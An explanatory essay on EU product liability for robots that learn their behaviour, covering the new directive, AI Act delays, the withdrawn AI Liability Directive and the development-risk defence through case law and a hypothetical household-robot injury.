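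Regulators' safety rules can make it easier for a victim to prove a defect. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines, including many robots. If a maker sold a robot without a required emergency stop meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court would presume that the robot was defective. A robot can meet every technical standard and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so following the rules is not a complete defence, unlike federal approval for some American medical devices.

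The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was supposed to add requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic record-keeping. But the EU has delayed many of them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

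Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that makers of robots that count as machinery could have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but the omnibus removes this overlap. The Commission must instead add the relevant AI requirements to the machinery rules in time for them to apply from August 2, 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

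Until then, someone injured by a robot will usually not be able to use a breach of these AI requirements to establish a defect. The delay matters most for records. If no other law requires a robot to keep a log, its maker can sell it without one, and the missing log will not create a presumption of defect. The victim would have to argue instead that the malfunction was obvious or that proof was too difficult.

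### National laws and early responses

Many member states are late in passing the laws the directive requires. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had passed them (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts and seven that had taken only early steps. It found no public progress in the other five, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria's justice ministry published a draft later that month, but Januschewsky reports that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

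The delay in writing the directive into national law could hurt victims, because the directive does not apply directly in disputes between people and companies. Someone injured in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the old national law, although courts must try to interpret it in line with the directive.

National laws also differ in content. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show that proving their case is too difficult, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this. According to Covington, Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not let courts use fines to enforce disclosure. A maker selling across Europe may find it simplest to keep records that satisfy the most demanding country.

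So far, there is more evidence of what lawyers advise than of what robot makers have done. Reed Smith lists five priorities for companies: working out where they could be liable, preparing for disclosure, reviewing contracts, checking how they handle updates and cybersecurity, and reassessing insurance. Only the check on updates and cybersecurity is clearly about safety. Preparing for disclosure may also help, since good records can help engineers find faults as well as lawyers defend claims. Contracts and insurance mostly decide who pays.

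Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that court rulings clarifying the new rules will take time. The Commission must publish an evaluation by December 9, 2030, covering costs, benefits and the availability of insurance. Because some countries adopted the rules on time and others were late, researchers might be able to compare the two groups. However, the comparison would miss safety improvements that a developer makes in every country at once by sending the same software to all of them.

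### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims outside product liability. In February 2025, it decided to withdraw the proposal. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* attributes the decision to a lack of agreement and to calls for simpler digital regulation.

For robots, the proposed law would have mattered most when a victim claimed that someone had been careless, because it would have made such claims easier to prove. Suppose a hospital ignores repeated warnings about a delivery robot, which then hits a patient. If the robot was not defective, the new product rules do not help the patient, who has to prove the hospital's fault under national law.

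Members of the European Parliament argued on October 22, 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable and do not call it innovative. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, and criticised the other side for demanding more regulation.

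The Commission says it supported the proposal but that national governments were reluctant. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela also said the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some of the same ground. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims.

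The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member responsible for the proposal in Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that dropping it would leave companies with 27 different national systems and hurt European start-ups. In an earlier debate reported in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, a Liberal member said that many of those she had consulted knew of no case that existing law failed to cover.

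Van Sparrentak's charger comparison is weaker for robots than for other AI, because the new directive already treats a defective robot much like a defective charger. Her point about testing is stronger, because a maker is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If a prototype injures a visitor during a trial in someone's home, the maker could argue that the trial didn't count as either, and the visitor might have to prove that the maker was careless instead.

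## The defence for defects nobody could have discovered

Under the new European directive, the maker of a defective robot can avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect. Whether this development-risk defence covers learned behaviour depends largely on how a court describes what went wrong. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the exact mistake that hurt someone, but engineers have known for years that trained systems make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Courts mostly read the defence narrowly in older cases about blood, bottles and airbags, and they do not appear to have applied it to a trained robot yet.

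### A compromise from 1985

The defence goes back to the debate that followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy around 1960. European lawmakers disagreed about who should pay when a product has a danger that science had not recognised. In 1976, the European Commission proposed that the manufacturer should pay. Industry and some governments feared that this would discourage innovation. As a compromise, the 1985 product liability directive made manufacturers strictly liable but excused them if they proved that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect.

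Each country could leave the defence out, though most kept it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body, such as blood.

The European Union has kept the defence in Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive, but knowledge that emerges after the sale now counts too, for as long as the maker controls the product.

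### Whose knowledge counts

The main ruling on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's version of the defence depended on whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission objected that a company could meet this test by taking its industry's usual precautions, which would turn strict liability into negligence.

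The Court read the directive strictly. To use the defence, a manufacturer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge and the safety practices of its industry do not matter. The Court still dismissed the case against Britain, because the Commission had not identified any British ruling that misapplied the defence and British law required judges to follow the directive.

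The Court left national judges to work out what "accessible" means. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had said that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know about, for example, research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. A robot developer would struggle to use this excuse today, because most AI research appears online in English and software can translate the rest. But if a rival had found the same fault in private tests and told nobody, its results would probably not count as accessible.

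This test is harder to meet than the one Tesla's supporters proposed under Florida's state-of-the-art statute, because a European court would disregard what other carmakers were doing at the time.

### Infected blood, an exploding bottle and an airbag

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in London because blood transfusions had infected them with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for at least part of that time they had no test that could find it in a particular bag. The blood authorities argued that the defect in each bag was therefore undiscoverable.

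Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument. In his view, the defence covers only unknown risks. Once people know that a type of product can have a certain defect, the producer is liable even if it had no way to find the defect in an individual unit. Burton also held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood. Later English judges have questioned how he decided what counts as a defect.

A court in Amsterdam had reached a different result in 1999. A patient had caught HIV from a transfusion because the donor's infection was too recent for the test to detect. The court accepted the defence, although everyone knew by then that blood could carry HIV.

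German courts have been closer to Burton. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, refused the defence to a company whose mineral-water bottle had exploded and injured a child. Wagner (2026) explains in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, that the court rules out the defence for manufacturing defects and allows it only for design defects and inadequate instructions. The defence therefore remains open for most learned behaviour, because every robot with the same model shares that behaviour and a flaw in it is a design defect.

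The same court's 2009 airbag ruling is more relevant to robots because it concerned a design. A driver steered onto a rough verge, and his side airbags went off although he had not hit anything. The sensors had apparently mistaken the jolts for a collision. He said the airbags injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke.

The court held that a maker cannot use the defence just because it could not foresee the specific failure. The defence applies only if nobody could have recognised the general risk that came with the chosen design. Carmakers already knew that airbag sensors could misfire, so the defence was not available. The court sent the case back to the lower court to determine whether the design was defective, so the driver had not yet won.

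### One accident, several possible defects

Suppose a household robot has learned to pick up shoes and leave them by the door. Its maker tested it for 50,000 hours in 400 homes. A visitor with an artificial leg is sitting on the sofa when the robot mistakes the shoe on her artificial foot for a loose one. It pulls hard, and she falls and breaks her hip. Engineers later find that the robot had learned to tell whether someone was wearing a shoe partly from small foot movements. Nobody had programmed this rule, and it had worked in every test.

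| How a court might describe the defect | Could anyone have discovered it before release? |
|---|---|
| The robot pulls this shoe, in this light and from this angle | Almost certainly not |
| It treats a shoe as loose if the foot inside stays still | Yes, by testing it with people who sit still or have artificial limbs |
| It can mistake part of a person for an object | Yes, vision systems often confuse one thing with another |
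| It can behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training | Yes, researchers published this years ago |

The maker would argue for a narrow description. No known method can list every shortcut that a neural network has learned, and testers can try only a sample of the situations a robot will meet. The blood cases provide the maker's best argument against the broadest description. Everyone knows that blood might carry a virus that science has not identified yet. If that general knowledge defeated the defence, a blood service could not use it even for a completely new virus, which is the kind of danger the defence is for. Similarly, if knowing that AI can fail unpredictably were enough to defeat the defence, no maker of a trained robot could use it.

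The visitor could reply that this weakness of trained systems is much better documented than an unknown virus. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain how behaviour learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory. NVIDIA and Google also warn customers about this in their robot models' documentation. The visitor could add that the airbag case did not require anyone to have foreseen that particular rough verge.

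The broadest description could hurt her in another way, because a court must find a defect before the defence matters. The public is probably not entitled to expect a robot that never makes a mistake in a new situation, so "it sometimes fails" may not count as a defect. She needs a description narrow enough to identify a real defect and broad enough that somebody could have discovered it. The second description in the table meets both conditions.

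A sensible rule would be to describe the defect at a level of detail that an engineer could have acted on before the accident. The maker would then lose this case, because testing around people who sit still or have artificial limbs is cheap and obvious for a robot that grabs shoes. If the robot had instead pulled the shoe only because a new type of lamp flickered in a way that disrupted its camera, and no existing test would have revealed the effect, the maker would have a good case for the defence, even though the visitor's injury was the same.

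If the court applies the presumption that helps victims when proof is too difficult, the maker has to show that nobody could have discovered a defect that the court has not precisely identified. But the maker can also cite the neural network's complexity as evidence that nobody could have found the defect.

The directive does not resolve this tension. Courts could resolve it by distinguishing between discovering a defect and explaining it. Testers can find that a robot pulls at people's feet even if no expert can explain why. The maker should therefore have to show that reasonable tests would have missed the behaviour, not just that the robot's network is hard to interpret.

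### Knowledge that arrives after the sale

Under the 1985 directive, a court considered only what people could have known when the product went on the market. Under the new directive, knowledge also counts if it emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, which for most robots means as long as it can send them updates. Great Britain still uses a rule similar to the 1985 one, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Northern Ireland will adopt the new European rule.

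The directive refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" during the period of control, so a maker might argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the directive, instead interprets the test as the knowledge available when the product left the maker's control or, if the maker still had control at the time of the accident, the knowledge available then. In practice, the maker has to keep following the research and correct any defects that become discoverable.

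Suppose the company has sold 10,000 of its shoe-collecting robots, and the lamp fault injures one person a month. The first accident report reveals the problem, but the company does nothing. Under the old rule, it could use the defence against everyone hurt over the next ten years, about 120 people, because nobody could have known about the fault when it sold the robots. At €40,000 each, their losses would come to €4.8 million. Under the German interpretation of the new rule, it could use the defence only against people hurt before the fault became discoverable. (Negligence law in some countries, including Germany, already required makers to monitor their products, so the old rule did not always leave later victims without a claim.)

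This gives developers a strong reason to investigate the first accident quickly, but it does not help the first victim, whose injury provides the warning that protects others.

The German bill gives makers no grace period to develop a fix. If researchers publish a new type of failure on Monday and a robot injures someone that way on Tuesday, the defect was already discoverable. A court might decide that the research was not yet accessible, but a developer would be unwise to count on this. It could build in a way to switch off a single function remotely, so that its robots stop collecting shoes, for example, while engineers work on the update.

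It may also be hard to tell who controls a robot. Wendehorst (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the same parliamentary hearing, calls the directive's definition of control one of its weak points. She also doubts that Germany's timing rule complies with the directive, which treats timing as only one of many factors in whether a product is defective. She expects the practical differences to be small and to concern mainly who has to prove what. But robots will raise awkward questions, such as when a maker can update a robot's navigation but not another company's gripper software, or when an owner has kept the robot offline for two years.

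### Research, testing and silence

Courts ask whether the defect could have been discovered, so a company that skips a standard test is no better off under this defence than one that runs it and ignores the result. The defence may encourage testing, because the company has to prove that nobody could have found the defect, and having run a wide range of tests without finding it is good evidence.

Makers have less incentive to do research that would make new kinds of defects discoverable. Suppose the $2 million a year in the earlier example of 10,000 robots paid for research into a test that nobody has invented yet, and still cut expected harm by $3 million. Without the research, the faults stay undiscoverable, and a maker that can use the defence pays nothing for them. The research would therefore cost the maker $2 million and save it nothing in damages, although society would gain $1 million.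 Without the defence, a maker that pays for all the harm would do the research because it would save $3 million in damages.

Judging knowledge over a longer period reduces this problem but does not remove it. If the faults eventually become discoverable through, for instance, accidents or university research, the maker pays for the harm that happens afterwards. Its own research is worth the cost only if the maker would otherwise have to pay for at least two thirds of the harm. If more than a third occurs before the faults become discoverable, the maker does better to wait for someone else to find them.

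Publishing is even less attractive. A developer that publishes a new way to find dangerous behaviour makes this knowledge accessible, so its competitors can lose the defence. Those competitors benefit from the research but also face more liability, so developers as a group have a reason to keep information about failures private.

Secrecy protects the developer itself less well. A developer that has already found the fault can hardly prove that nobody could have discovered it, and the new disclosure rules could force it to reveal its test results. But those rules apply only to the company the victim is suing, so if a competitor had privately found the same fault two years earlier, the victim would probably never find out.

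Each published report of a driverless-car crash makes it harder for another company to claim that nobody could have known about that type of failure. Requiring companies to publish similar reports for household robots would spread safety information and narrow the defence. Nobody has measured whether the defence leads companies to do less research or publish less of it, so these effects remain predictions.

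### Whether full liability would deter new products

The opposite worry is that companies would develop fewer new products without the defence. In 2004, the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, studied the defence's economic effects for the Commission. It concluded that the defence encourages innovation by lowering its risks and lets companies spend on research what they would otherwise spend on insurance. It also expected high-risk industries to have trouble buying insurance for undiscoverable defects at a reasonable price. The study relied largely on economic reasoning and the views of people in the affected industries, so it is better evidence of companies' fears than of how they would have acted without the defence.

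The insurance argument is stronger for humanoid robots than for most products because insurers know so little about these robots. In Galasso and Luo's model, however, higher liability discourages new technology only when the technology is riskier than what it replaces. A developer may not know whether its robot is riskier if the robot could have defects that nobody can discover.

Wagner supports keeping the defence, but his evidence suggests that it matters less than either side assumes. In about 40 years, there is no known German case in which a manufacturer used it successfully. One reason is that a safety technology invented later does not make an older product defective, so a manufacturer facing an unknown danger may not need the defence. If it never succeeds, abolishing it would barely change the damages that companies pay to victims. The defence could still affect settlements, which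 do not appear in published rulings. Learned behaviour might also be the first type of defect for which companies often use it, since German courts allow it for design defects.

Evidence from countries without the defence is limited. Finland has not allowed the defence under the old directive, and global companies still sell products there. But Finland has just over 1% of the EU's population, so few companies would cancel a new product because of Finnish law.

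German medicines are a better test. After thalidomide, Germany made drug companies liable for harmful side effects even if nobody could have discovered them. The law caps total compensation at €120 million per drug and requires companies to have insurance or similar security. Companies have kept developing drugs under this system for almost 50 years, though nobody can tell how many more they would have developed without it. The new directive lets countries keep special liability systems that existed in July 1985, and Covington notes that Germany's bill leaves certain medicines to the older drug law.

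A similar system could suit household robots. The maker would pay for undiscoverable defects up to a fixed amount and would have to insure against them, so the first victims would receive compensation and a start-up would know the most it could owe. But the maker would have no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, which matters when thousands of robots can fail at once.

### Which countries keep the defence

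Article 18 of the new directive lets a country that already excludes the defence continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by December 9, 2026. Other countries can exclude it only for specific categories of products, and only if this serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary. They must first tell the Commission and then wait six months, or until the Commission gives its opinion.

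In August 2026, Covington counted nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions. The table combines Covington's survey with Faegre Drinker's June survey and adds the old rules in three countries that had taken no significant public steps towards a new law by then.

| Country | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Keep the defence |
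| Germany | Keeps it, except for genetically modified products |
| Hungary | Keeps it, with limits for medicines |
| Finland | Draft law has no such defence |
| Luxembourg | Old law excludes it for all products |
| Spain | Old law excludes it for food and medicines |
| France | Old law excludes it for products made from the human body |

Some of these positions come from drafts. Germany has since passed its law, which appeared in the official gazette on October 27, according to Januschewsky. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed the government's bill in November, but the new rules would not start until January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

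None of the exceptions in the table is specifically for AI or robots, but Germany's reason for its exception could apply to them. The Bundesregierung argues that genetic engineering may cause harm that nobody could foresee during development, and that injured people should still be able to claim compensation. A robot that learns its behaviour from data may also cause harm that nobody could foresee.

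Wagner sees no reason to extend the exception. He finds it hard to justify excluding the defence for only some products, and thinks a country should exclude it for every manufacturer or none. Article 18 prevents Germany from excluding it for every manufacturer. A country could still try to exclude it for household robots or driverless cars, but would have to show why their victims need more protection than people hurt by other new products. Its best argument would be that these machines can injure strangers who never chose to take part in testing a new technology.
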